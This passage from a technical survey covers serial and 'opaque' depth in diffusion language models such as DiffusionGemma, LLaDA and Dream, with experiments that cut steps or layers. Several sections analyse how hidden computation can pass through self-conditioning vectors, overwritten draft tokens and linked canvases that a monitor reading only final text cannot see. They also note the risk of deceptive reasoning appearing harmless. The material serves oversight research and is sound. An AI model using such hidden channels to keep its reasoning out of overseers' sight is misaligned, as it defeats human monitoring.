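Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the network has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that all tokens share. The two models have the same stack of layers, so any difference in their opaque depth must come mainly from what happens between passes.

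DiffusionGemma uses the same weights both to encode the prompt and finished canvases from left to right and to denoise the current canvas. A denoising pass takes in the canvas tokens and one self-conditioning vector per position. A small extra network transforms each vector, and the model adds the result to the token embedding at that position before the first layer.

The sampler divides the network's scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities. The temperature falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps, and lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens.

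These probabilities determine how the model mixes word vectors to form the next self-conditioning vectors. If the model gives "noon" 60%, "midnight" 30% and "dawn" 10% at some position, it mixes the vectors for those three words in the same proportions.

The sampler accepts a candidate token if the entropies of all the more certain positions add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose the five most certain positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40. The entropies before each position add up to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.17, so the sampler accepts the first four candidates and puts random tokens everywhere else.

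A rejected position loses its candidate token but keeps its self-conditioning vector. The canvas might show a random word there while the vector still carries the mixture of "noon", "midnight" and "dawn" to the next step. In early steps, when the sampler accepts few positions, the vectors probably hold most of what the model has computed. Shen, Ku and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Block Ahead* that one cannot tell from the tokens alone how far a canvas has progressed, because every position contains an ordinary token from the start.

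### Depth with readable and unreadable drafts

Engels and colleagues ran the depth program on both models with a context of 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, they treated the drafts (the canvas and the vectors) as readable in one calculation and unreadable in another.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque depth | Multiple of Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable drafts | 23,571 | 1.1 |
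| DiffusionGemma, unreadable drafts, 12 steps | about 160,000 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable drafts, 16 steps | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable drafts, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The figures for 12 and 16 steps are estimates that assume every step adds the same depth. Going from one step to 48 adds 584,445, or 12,435 for each of the 47 extra steps. The model stops early on most canvases, so Engels and colleagues give 12 to 16 steps as the usual range, and the multiple is normally about 8 to 10. But a canvas that runs to the cap has a depth of 608,016, and Redwood Research considers the maximum depth in practice the most important figure to track.

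If opaque depth were a simple count of layers, 48 denoising steps would have 48 times the depth of one Gemma 4 pass. The program gives a smaller multiple because it assigns each step only about 60% of the depth of a Gemma 4 pass. Sorting probably explains much of the gap. A mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens by expert so that each expert can process its tokens together, and sorting 256,000 tokens takes more depth than sorting 256.

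Engels and colleagues note that this sort only makes the calculation more efficient and adds no real serial depth, but the program still counts it. Counting it may also be why the program gives the 26B model a higher bound than the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts and a bound of 13,750. Without the sort, the multiples for unreadable drafts would probably be closer to the number of steps, so a 12-step canvas might have nearly 12 times Gemma 4's opaque depth instead of 7.6 times.

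### What passes from one step to the next

In plain masked diffusion, a step passes on only the tokens that the model has filled in. The model discards its predictions for positions that stay blank and recomputes them at the next step. Filled tokens never change, so the tokens carrying any intermediate result that a later step depends on all appear in the finished text. The text leaves out only the order in which the model filled the positions.

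A model that can revise its tokens can store an intermediate result in one and overwrite it later, so the final text doesn't show the result. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, but to write "Gold" instead of any 3 in the units place. When the model succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the later numbers and then replaced it with "Gold".

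This difference matters to an overseer who sees only the finished text. With plain masked diffusion, that text contains every token that linked one step to the next, so at most one pass occurs without producing a visible token. With revisable tokens, the hidden computation can extend over the whole canvas, even if every draft consists of ordinary words, so the overseer would also have to keep the drafts. Engels and colleagues warn that a monitor that also reads the predictions from every step would need much longer and more expensive prompts.

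Self-conditioning adds a channel that can carry far more information than the tokens. A token from DiffusionGemma's vocabulary can carry about 18 bits, so a full canvas of 256 tokens can carry about 4,600 bits. A vector of 2,000 numbers with 16 bits each could in principle carry 32,000 bits at a single position.

DiffusionGemma's vectors have less freedom than this because each one starts as a mixture of known token vectors, usually with most of the weight on a few. Engels and colleagues say their results rely heavily on this feature, and that a different architecture or much more reinforcement learning could make the vectors considerably harder to read.

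| Design | What passes between steps | What the finished text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain masked diffusion | Filled tokens | The order of filling |
| Uniform diffusion with tokens only | All tokens on the canvas | Tokens that later steps replaced |
| DiffusionGemma | All tokens on the canvas and a vector for each position | Replaced tokens and all the vectors |

DiffusionGemma normally starts each canvas with vectors of zeros, so only finished text carries over from one canvas to the next. To make the model faster, Shen and colleagues denoise the next canvas in the same pass as the current one and let the next canvas attend to the current one. When the model finishes the current canvas, the next one takes its place, keeping its draft tokens and vectors, and another canvas starts behind it.

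With this method, finished text no longer separates the canvases. Information can move from the vectors of one canvas into those of the next while both are still drafts, and so on to the end of the answer. If the drafts are unreadable, the longest opaque path can therefore run through every denoising pass of the answer. At ten passes per canvas, the longest opaque path in a 20-canvas answer would be 200 passes instead of ten.

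The same change reduces total serial depth. On ten benchmarks, the method raised tokens per forward pass from 15.64 to 22.25, so the model made about 30% fewer passes for the same amount of text. Average accuracy fell by 1.37 percentage points. The gain depended on the vectors. When Shen and colleagues withheld them from the waiting canvas, the model generated text 19.9% more slowly than without the method. A developer who cared only about speed would therefore have a reason to pass the vectors between canvases.

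### Replacing steps with text

A model can keep its total serial depth constant by writing more canvases as it takes fewer steps on each. For a network with L layers that writes K canvases, going from 48 steps to 12 takes four times as many canvases:

L × 48 × K = L × 12 × 4K

A 1,024-token answer fills four canvases, which take 192 steps at 48 steps per canvas. At 12 steps per canvas, the model needs 16 canvases, or 4,096 tokens, to reach 192 steps. The encoding passes between canvases also add depth, and when they are counted, the model needs just over 15 canvases to match the depth of the four-canvas answer.

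The longer answer would be easier to oversee if the drafts are unreadable, because finished text would interrupt the computation every 12 steps instead of every 48. But lengthening the answer enough to compensate fully would cancel the gain in speed, because the model would run its network about as many times as before. The user would wait about as long for an answer with four times as much text. To get answers sooner on the same hardware, a developer has to accept less total serial depth or make each pass faster.

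DiffusionGemma's developers accepted less serial depth per answer. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* says that the second stage of training raised tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20 and cut output length almost in half. Together, these changes reduced the number of passes per answer to roughly an eighth of what it had been. Outputs would have had to become about four times longer to keep that number the same.

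The final DiffusionGemma model writes an average of 4,001 tokens on seven benchmarks, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4. Over the full set of evaluations, it uses less than 5% as many forward passes as Gemma 4. At its current ratio of passes to tokens, DiffusionGemma would have to write more than 20 times as much text to match Gemma 4's number of passes.

The model still spends more serial computation on harder tasks. These figures from the report are for its thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before it answers:

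| Benchmark | Average steps per canvas | Tokens per answer | Forward passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.1 | 883 | 43 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 9.4 | 1,174 | 56 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 12.6 | 6,445 | 391 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 15.1 | 5,647 | 443 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.1 | 11,622 | 960 |

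DiffusionGemma uses nearly twice as many steps per canvas on Codeforces as on GSM8K, but its answers are 13 times longer, so most of the additional serial computation comes from writing more text. The necessity argument would predict this pattern, but DiffusionGemma may instead have inherited a habit of writing at length about hard problems from Gemma 4.

### Which states count as readable

The largest uncertainty in DiffusionGemma's depth is whether its drafts are readable, which changes the 48-step bound by a factor of about 26. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this to judgement but suggest two ways to decide: testing whether people or an AI monitor can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone, and looking at how developers trained the model. If training put little pressure on a state other than to resemble human text, its words should have their ordinary meanings.

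They count a typical diffusion model's drafts as readable because of how the model is trained. It learns to predict clean text in a single step, so nothing in training makes its drafts more useful to later steps at the expense of their meaning. They also count mixtures of tokens as readable, although a mixture can represent many more possibilities than one token.

They add that the argument no longer holds in this form if training runs several steps before scoring the result, because the model could then learn to produce drafts that help later steps. DiffusionGemma's second stage of training generated text over many steps and rewarded good results, so the argument is weaker for it than for a model that has only learned to denoise. Engels and colleagues rely on tests of the model itself, in which its performance held up when the vectors could contain only a few likely tokens.

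Redwood Research proposes a rule that developers can apply before they train anything. A state counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can contain only tokens that got their meanings from that training, apart from a few special tokens with clear meanings of their own.
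- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training must also not adjust the state directly, as a continuous quantity, to suit later layers. Redwood Research calls the resulting measure NLS depth, where NL stands for natural language and S for separated. It allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and limits the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, this gives approximately

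NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors inside the network, S is the context length in tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 numbers and a context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Redwood Research gives 1,954.

This is less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for the same model, mainly because one gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which takes three levels under their rules. Depths from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Redwood Research recommends that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

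LLaDA and Dream, another masked diffusion model, are shallow under this rule because they carry only tokens and blanks from step to step, so the opaque path ends after every pass. DiffusionGemma also carries forward mixtures of token vectors. These mixtures can represent things that no single token can, and Gemma 4 never received them as input in its original training. Redwood Research therefore does not count them as readable, and the opaque path continues through all the steps of a canvas.

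The difference is large even with few steps. By the formula, one pass through a network with 30 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a context of 262,144 tokens has an NLS depth of 2,490. If only tokens pass between steps, the depth stays at 2,490 however many steps the network runs. If vectors pass too, the depth is about 30,000 for 12 steps and 120,000 for 48. According to Redwood Research, no open model that reasons in written text has an NLS depth above 17,000. To stay below that level while passing vectors, this network could run at most six steps.

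The two standards conflict over mixtures of tokens, partly because of disagreement about how well interpretation methods will work on future models. Redwood Research thinks the attempt by Engels and colleagues to interpret the vectors is worthwhile, but it doubts that such methods can fully replace reading a model's written reasoning and expects them to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues say that their argument "is not airtight" and that people might mistake deceptive reasoning for harmless text after translating the vectors into tokens.

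Tests are better evidence about DiffusionGemma as it is now, since the rule would classify its vectors as unreadable whatever the tests found. The rule is more useful to a developer choosing an architecture, who has no trained model to test. Unlike the tests, the rule would miss reinforcement learning gradually turning a model's written reasoning into gibberish, because the model's NLS depth would stay the same. Redwood Research accepts this limitation so that developers can calculate the measure in advance.

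The paper also acknowledges the flaw that a long calculation can add depth without adding any ability to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an autoregressive model, repeats a simple normalisation many times in each of its 61 layers. The repetitions add 12,200 to its NLS depth, although each normalisation works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Small differences in depth between architectures may therefore mean little for oversight.

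### Text that a model writes in parallel

Redwood Research also doubts that its rule is strict enough for models like LLaDA. It suspects that text diffusion will produce less legible reasoning than writing from left to right, even when only tokens pass between steps, because the reasoning happens all over the canvas at once and the drafts may look garbled. Redwood expects this difference in legibility to grow if developers train diffusion models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

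It therefore considers adding a condition that a model may write only a small amount of text in each pass. A sentence per pass would be acceptable, but 10,000 tokens would be concerning. A 256-token canvas falls in between. If the limit excluded a canvas of that size, LLaDA would count as deep too, and cutting its steps would reduce its opaque depth.

Redwood Research left this condition out of its main definition because it does not expect the condition to make much difference at present. It also mentions a counterargument to the condition, which is that a model that can pass on only a few tokens has a stronger incentive to encode hidden information in them.

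Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measure, because people can understand a state without understanding how the model reached it. In their example, one draft is "The answer is 8" and the next is "The answer is 7". Both are readable, and a reader can see that the model's best guess changed, but not why. In an autoregressive chain of thought, the sentences between two such guesses often give the reason, whereas a diffusion model with the same opaque depth can leave it out.

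## Experiments that cut steps or layers in a trained model

Researchers can test how much of the available serial depth a trained model uses by changing only how it decodes. A model that solves the same problems with a quarter of the steps did not need the other three quarters for serial computation. If it fails with fewer steps, the cause may be too little depth or factorisation error.

Most of these experiments use LLaDA or Dream, a 7-billion-parameter masked model that started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model.

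### Tasks with one right answer and tasks with many

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 17 tasks that measures how much parallel decoding lowers output quality. Ten tasks involve a queue of customers, five involve writing a short text, and two are puzzles. The main tests use LLaDA 1.5, a later 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA, and keep the tasks simple by limiting queues to three to six names.

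Some similar tasks differ in how many answers are acceptable. For example, there is one right answer when the task is to replace the customer at a given place in the queue, but several when any one customer can be replaced. When the prompt determines every token of the answer, an ideal predictor makes no factorisation error, so comparing such tasks helps separate sampling problems from other weaknesses.

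| Task | Acceptable answers | Accuracy at one token per step | Accuracy at more tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the queue | One | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Replace the customer at a given place | One | Below 50% | Stable |
| Replace any one customer | Several | Nearly perfect | Falls quickly |
| Shuffle the queue | Many | Nearly perfect | Falls fastest, to zero |

Finding a given place in a queue takes more work than picking any place, and the model often gets it wrong, but filling several positions at once does not make it less accurate. Shuffling the queue takes almost no calculation, but a model that fills two positions in the same step may put the same customer in both. A shortage of depth would not produce this pattern. When shuffling four customers and filling two positions per step, even an ideal model avoids a repeat with probability 3/4 in the first step and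 1/2 in the second, so it succeeds 3/8 of the time. If it fills all four positions at once, it succeeds about 9% of the time. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5 on list tasks like these and measured accuracies that followed the formula for these probabilities.

Fine-tuning on the queue tasks also raised accuracy on replacing a given customer from below 50% to nearly 100%. With several tokens per step, accuracy on this task stayed high, but accuracy on shuffling and on replacing any customer still fell. The original errors in replacing a given customer therefore came from training, while the losses on the other two tasks came from sampling.

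The results for reversing the queue are harder to interpret, because the task has only one right answer, yet accuracy depended on the rule for choosing which positions to fill. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which could mean too little depth per pass or too little training. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, reversed queues of up to 20 names almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the queues grew.

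On the text tasks, generating several tokens per step again did more harm when the model had more freedom in its wording. With one token per step, grammar scores were nearly perfect on all the tasks. With more tokens per step, the scores fell least for paraphrasing, where the source text limits the wording, and most for building a sentence out of unrelated words.

The puzzles are Sudoku, which has a unique solution, and Latin squares, which have many. A Latin square is a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. LLaDA 1.5 did better on Latin squares than on Sudoku at one token per step but lost that advantage as the number of tokens per step rose, so sampling evidently causes an additional loss on Latin squares. Sudoku requires chains of deductions, so any loss there might reflect missing depth, but the benchmark does not vary the length of those chains.

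### Letting the model choose how many positions to fill

The simplest way to cut steps is to fill a fixed number of positions at each step. Threshold unmasking instead fills every position where the model's confidence exceeds a set level, or only the most confident position if none does, so the number of positions filled per step varies with the text.

On ParallelBench, strict confidence thresholds gave a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than filling a fixed number of positions per step, but loose thresholds failed abruptly. For example, if the task is to replace any one of ten customers, each original name has a 90% chance of staying. This exceeds a threshold of 0.8, so the model fills all ten positions at once and replaces nobody.

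Kang and colleagues also calculated how well an oracle would do if it picked the best threshold for each question after seeing which thresholds led to a correct answer. The oracle was more accurate than any single threshold, and much faster than thresholds of similar accuracy, so no single threshold suits every question. But a real decoder could probably not match the oracle, because the oracle in effect gets several attempts at each question and keeps the best.

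Having the model write out intermediate steps before the answer also reduced the losses. Tokens in the final answer then depend less on one another, because the model has already made the choices in the earlier text. The outputs were eight times longer, so this did not make the model faster overall. The benefit can also be explained without serial depth, since a model can choose an order for a shuffled queue in the intermediate steps and then copy it into the answer.

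### A fixed cut in steps on mathematics and code

In *dParallel*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested LLaDA and Dream before retraining them. They used four benchmarks: GSM8K, with 1,319 school mathematics questions in its test set; MATH, with 5,000 competition problems; and HumanEval and MBPP, with 164 and 500 short programming problems. All answers had 256 positions. The shortened runs filled these in blocks of 32, using either 64 steps of four tokens each or a confidence threshold.

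| Model and benchmark | 256 steps | 64 fixed steps | Threshold (average steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 75.7% | 68.6% | 75.5% (72) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 33.5% | 26.3% | 33.2% (97) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 38.4% | 19.5% | 37.2% (77) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 42.4% | 19.6% | 41.6% (68) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 82.9% | 59.0% | 81.9% (61) |
| Dream, MATH | 39.5% | 16.7% | 38.9% (93) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 52.4% | 16.5% | 53.1% (71) |
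| Dream, MBPP | 58.8% | 25.0% | 56.4% (43) |

The threshold recovered almost all the accuracy that the fixed schedule lost. On MBPP, Dream did so in 43 steps, a third fewer than the fixed schedule's 64. If the model had failed at 64 steps because it lacked total depth, it should not have succeeded at 43.

The two methods distribute their steps differently, which weakens the comparison. The fixed schedule uses eight steps on every block, including blocks that hold only padding after the answer ends. The threshold method can fill a block of padding in one step and use the remaining steps on the answer.

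This probably explains little of the gap. In similar tests in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Oved and Wolf, 2026), Dream wrote about 112 tokens per MBPP answer before the padding, judging by its speed and time per answer. That fills four blocks, so the fixed schedule gives the answer 32 steps. The threshold method could give it at most 39, since the four padding blocks need at least one step each. Missing depth could lower the score by 31 percentage points only if its effect set in very suddenly between 32 and 39 steps. However, these are averages, and the threshold method may have given the hardest programs many more steps.

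### Fewer steps with a better choice of tokens

Oved and Wolf reduced the number of steps further by estimating which tokens are safe to fill in together. They define the coupling between two positions as the change in the model's confidence at one when it fills in the other. For example, if filling in "Marie" raises the model's confidence in "Curie" but lowers its confidence in "Bohr", the model can fill in "Marie" and "Curie" at the same step but should not fill in "Marie" and "Bohr" together.

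The decoder measures these effects with probes, which are trial versions of the current block with one more token filled in. The probes run alongside the main calculation in the same forward pass, so they add arithmetic but hardly any serial depth (one extra pass per answer). The weights do not change. Oved and Wolf ran the method on the full test sets of the same four benchmarks, again with 256 positions per answer:

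| Model and benchmark | 256 steps | Confidence threshold (steps) | Measured coupling (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 77.9% | 78.2% (79) | 76.3% (40) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 33.8% | 33.4% (97) | 31.2% (48) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 41.5% | 42.7% (79) | 39.0% (40) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 30.0% | 30.2% (71) | 29.0% (32) |
| Dream, GSM8K | 75.1% | 75.0% (62) | 75.1% (41) |
| Dream, MATH | 38.2% | 38.3% (115) | 35.8% (52) |
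| Dream, HumanEval | 52.4% | 55.5% (91) | 48.2% (40) |
| Dream, MBPP | 54.0% | 56.0% (64) | 53.6% (34) |

Cutting LLaDA's denoising steps from 256 to 40 lowered its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, by less than two points. Because the model has 32 layers, this reduced its serial depth by about 84%, from 8,192 layer applications to about 1,280.

A control experiment shows how much the choice of tokens matters. Oved and Wolf shuffled the measured couplings among pairs of positions, so the decoder used real values for the wrong pairs. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76.3% to 40.1%, although it took slightly more steps (45 instead of 40). On MBPP it fell from 29.0% to 8.6% at about 31 steps. Total serial depth was almost the same, so too little depth cannot explain these losses. Some of the loss may come from filling in an answer before the working that should lead to it, as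 well as from clashes between tokens.

Mean-field decoding is an earlier rule that avoids filling positions with similar predictions in the same step. On MATH, Dream scored 2.1 points lower with measured coupling than with mean-field decoding (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.2) and took 52 steps instead of 100. Both the rule and the number of steps changed, so this drop does not measure the effect of fewer steps alone. With a stricter threshold, measured coupling came within 0.8 points of mean-field decoding using 39% fewer steps.

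### Whether harder problems lose more

If missing depth causes the losses, they should be larger on problems that need longer calculations. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracies for LLaDA and Dream at several fixed speeds, with outputs of 1,024 positions. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

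| Model and benchmark | 1 token per step | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 66.5% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA, MATH-500 | 30.4% | 28.0% | 20.6% | 17.8% |
| LLaDA, GPQA | 20.8% | 18.8% | 12.5% | not reported |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.9% | 58.5% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Dream, MATH-500 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 11.4% | 8.8% |
| Dream, GPQA | 26.1% | 14.7% | 5.8% | not reported |

At four tokens per step, Dream keeps 51% of its GSM8K score but only 25% of its MATH-500 score, while LLaDA keeps 70% and 59%, respectively. Both models lose more percentage points on GSM8K, however, because their original scores were higher there. The share of the score kept is the better measure here, since a low original score limits how many points a model can lose.

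Even so, the larger share lost on MATH-500 does not show that the model lacked depth. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, with more symbols that must agree and so more chances for inconsistency. The GPQA results suggest that whole outputs were breaking down. The questions normally come with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but Dream scored 5.8% at three tokens per step. Li and colleagues extract the final answer automatically from a fixed format, and most of these outputs probably contained no usable answer.

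Depth also poorly explains the results on code. In the *dParallel* tests, LLaDA kept 91% of its GSM8K score at four tokens per step but only 46% of its MBPP score. Short programs do not obviously need longer chains of calculation than school mathematics, but a single mismatched name or bracket can make a program fail.

The 7-billion-parameter uniform diffusion model Sumi shows the opposite ordering. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained it from scratch and varied the number of tokens it fills per step from 1 to 32. On HumanEval and MBPP, the number of correct answers stayed within one or two of the starting level up to four tokens per step, but on GSM8K it fell at two. A set of three-object logic puzzles showed no clear trend.

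Each test had only 30 questions. On the full benchmarks, Sumi solves 23% of HumanEval, 27% of MBPP and 33% of GSM8K, or about seven, eight and ten questions out of 30. One or two answers make up a sizeable part of such scores, so these tests are weak evidence that performance "stayed level".

The tasks also had different output lengths. In the main evaluation, Sumi had 64 positions for a GSM8K answer and 256 for a program. If the speed tests used the same lengths, two tokens per step on GSM8K and eight on MBPP both mean 32 steps. MBPP accuracy dropped sharply at eight tokens per step, so in that case both tasks lost accuracy when the number of steps fell from 64 to 32. For this 36-layer network, those step counts correspond to 2,304 and 1,152 layer applications. A limit on total depth would predict this match, but with so few questions it could easily be a coincidence.

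Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Reasoning*, varied the number of steps from 1 to 1,024 on BigGSM, a set of longer arithmetic word problems. When LLaDA and Dream wrote answers of about 80 tokens in 128 positions, accuracy fell by more than 10% with 64 steps and by about 40% with 32. Extra steps helped most on easier problems and made little difference on those beyond the models' ability.

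This result does not rule out a depth limit. Extra steps can help only on problems the model knows how to solve, so results on the hardest problems are weak evidence about depth. It would be useful to take problems that a model solves reliably at one token per step, sort them by the length of the calculation, and check which ones it fails first as the number of steps falls.

The measured-coupling results come closer to such a comparison, because the method avoids many clashes. LLaDA lost 2% of its GSM8K score and 8% of its MATH score, while Dream lost nothing on GSM8K and 6% on MATH. A depth limit could explain the larger losses on MATH, but Oved and Wolf chose their settings on GSM8K training questions, so the method may suit GSM8K better. Stricter thresholds also narrowed the MATH losses with a modest increase in steps.

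### Why the models drift back to writing from left to right

A masked model can fill its positions in any order, but it mostly works from left to right. Li and colleagues measure this tendency as the share of tokens that the model places in the leftmost remaining blank, which is 1 for strict left-to-right writing. When the models filled the positions with the most confident predictions first, LLaDA scored 0.73 and Dream 0.92. Fast-dLLM, a widely used method for faster decoding, raised these scores to 0.87 and 0.94.

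The *dParallel* tests show how this happens. At each step the model predicts every blank but is confident about only a few, mostly next to existing text. Filling those in gives it enough context to be confident about the next few, so confidence spreads along the text.

Li and colleagues attribute the left-to-right tendency largely to training data. They used an autoregressive model to measure how much easier a passage is to predict when the passages before it are visible, and found strong dependence in both ordinary web text and written mathematical reasoning. Further training on long written solutions raised LLaDA's left-to-right score from 0.73 to 0.81.

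To test whether order matters, they made the models fill positions in random order while keeping the number of steps and tokens the same. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 collapsed. LLaDA did so badly with completely random positions that they had to restrict it to random order within successive blocks. Total serial depth was unchanged, but in random order the answer may come before the working, which is the drawback behind Svete and Sabharwal's theorem.

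*Beyond Surface Reasoning* describes this as a conflict between parallel decoding and step-by-step reasoning. On easy problems, the models could work out of order. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model might write the solution, −1, within a few denoising steps and complete the derivation afterwards. In a sample of simple problems, over 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of the denoising steps. On harder problems, the answers appeared later and the models wrote in an order closer to left to right.

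The paper attributes the change to uncertainty. Without the intermediate stages of a calculation, many possibilities remain for a late stage, so a model that fills in its most confident positions first will leave that stage until later. The paper also offers a proof that sequential tasks have this property. But when a problem has only one correct answer, any uncertainty about that answer comes from the network's limited depth or training. Waiting is then a sensible way to get more serial computation, and an easy problem needs less waiting because one pass is enough.

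If a model reasons from left to right, cutting steps makes each pass cover a longer stretch of the reasoning. At 40 steps, a 200-token solution advances by five tokens per pass on average. This does no harm if the five tokens are "so the total cost is", but it may greatly reduce accuracy if they contain two dependent multiplications. Unlike a fixed schedule, a threshold or coupling rule can spend more passes on the multiplications and fewer elsewhere. Such adaptive rules therefore also put serial computation where the solution needs it, which makes the two explanations harder to separate on ordinary mathematics problems.

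Steps beyond one per token helped little. On BigGSM, accuracy levelled off after 512 steps and then slipped from 44.9% to 44.4%, a difference too small to support the paper's claim that too much denoising does harm. Ye and colleagues gave Sumi up to seven further passes over each finished answer. The model kept overwriting tokens, but at most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version, and only one of 120 answers changed. A model that can revise its text therefore does not necessarily use the added depth to improve it.

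### Skipping layers instead of steps

Researchers can also reduce total serial depth by removing layers, and they can do this without changing the number of steps or the number of tokens per step. The advantage is that any loss in quality is then not a direct result of sampling more tokens together.

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *Skip to the Good Part*, skipped layers in LLaDA, Dream and Qwen2.5 without retraining the models. They skipped layers that barely change the vectors passing through them, as measured by a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction), and avoided skipping adjacent layers. They tested the models on school and competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

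| Model | Layers skipped | Share of the original score, across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 2 of 32 | 100% to 123% |
| LLaDA | 6 of 32 | 88% to 102% |
| LLaDA | 8 of 32 | 63% to 92% |
| Dream | 2 of 28 | 61% to 81% |
| Qwen2.5 | 2 of 28 | 35% to 75% |

LLaDA can lose six layers with little harm. Over 256 steps, this reduces the longest chain of layer applications from 8,192 to 6,656, the same reduction as cutting the steps from 256 to 208. At least on these benchmarks, steps times layers therefore overstates the serial computation that LLaDA needs.

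The poor results for Dream and Qwen2.5 are less informative than good results, which would show that the removed layers were dispensable. Every layer learned to work with the output of the one before it, so removing some layers gives the later ones vectors unlike any they saw in training. This can break the model even if the missing layers did no sequential reasoning, so the failures do not show that the models were short of depth.

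Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to training. In LLaDA, which learned by denoising from the start, early layers change the vectors very little and later layers do most of the refining. Dream's layers behave much like those of Qwen2.5, even after diffusion training. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one model of each kind, and LLaDA and Dream also differ in training data and number of layers. LLaDA's spare layers are weak evidence that DiffusionGemma has them too, because DiffusionGemma, like Dream, began as an autoregressive model.

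Skipping two layers raised some of LLaDA's scores, by as much as 23% on one benchmark. The skipped layers may have been slightly harmful, but a gain that large suggests a low starting score or a noisy test. The ranges across benchmarks do not show whether skipping layers hurts long calculations more than short ones, which would be more useful to know.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

A test of depth needs prompts that determine every output token, outputs of fixed length, and problems that differ only in how many dependent operations they take. ParallelBench has tasks with fixed answers, but reversing six names does not take a longer chain of operations than reversing three. Rule 110, the row-updating rule described earlier, is a better way to scale difficulty.

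The task could be to compute a row of 16 cells after r updates, with the starting row and a number r between 1 and 32 given in the prompt. The model would always write 32 rows, or 512 cells with one token each. Rows 1 to r would show the successive updates, and the remaining rows would repeat row r, so the last row would always be the answer. The output length would therefore be the same for every r, and the prompt would determine every output token.

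Researchers would first train the model until it solved every value of r at one token per step. They would then limit the number of steps and let the model fill in every position it was confident about at each step, and the rest at the last step. Filling a fixed number of positions per step would spoil the test by forcing the model to fill in rows it had not yet computed.

If one pass can compute two updates, eight steps should be enough for r = 16 and sixteen steps for r = 32. Depth would therefore show up as a boundary that moves in proportion to the number of steps:

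| Result when steps fall | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only problems with large r fail, and the limit on r halves when the steps halve | Too little serial depth |
| Problems fail equally at every r | Poor prediction or a badly chosen filling rule |
| Nothing fails | Spare depth, or a shortcut for these rows |

The shuffled-cups task from the section on proofs would be a control, because a model that has learned to combine shuffles in pairs should need only one more step when the number of shuffles doubles. A task with several valid rows to choose from would measure factorisation error separately.

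Researchers could use the same test to check whether steps and layers are interchangeable. They could train networks with 12 and 24 layers instead of skipping layers in a trained one. If the product of steps and layers is what matters, 12 layers with 16 steps should reach about the same r as 24 layers with eight steps.

In models with self-conditioning, an experiment can also add passes that don't change any tokens. The self-conditioning vectors can still carry new results from one pass to the next, so serial depth increases while the number of tokens filled at each update stays the same. In a plain masked model, a pass that fills no positions leaves the next pass with exactly the same input, so it adds no useful depth.

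## Training models to work with fewer steps

The experiments in the previous section did not change the networks' weights. Training can reduce the number of steps further because it changes what the network predicts in a single pass. In step distillation, the teacher is the slow, many-step version of the model and the student is the fast version, although both usually start from the same weights.

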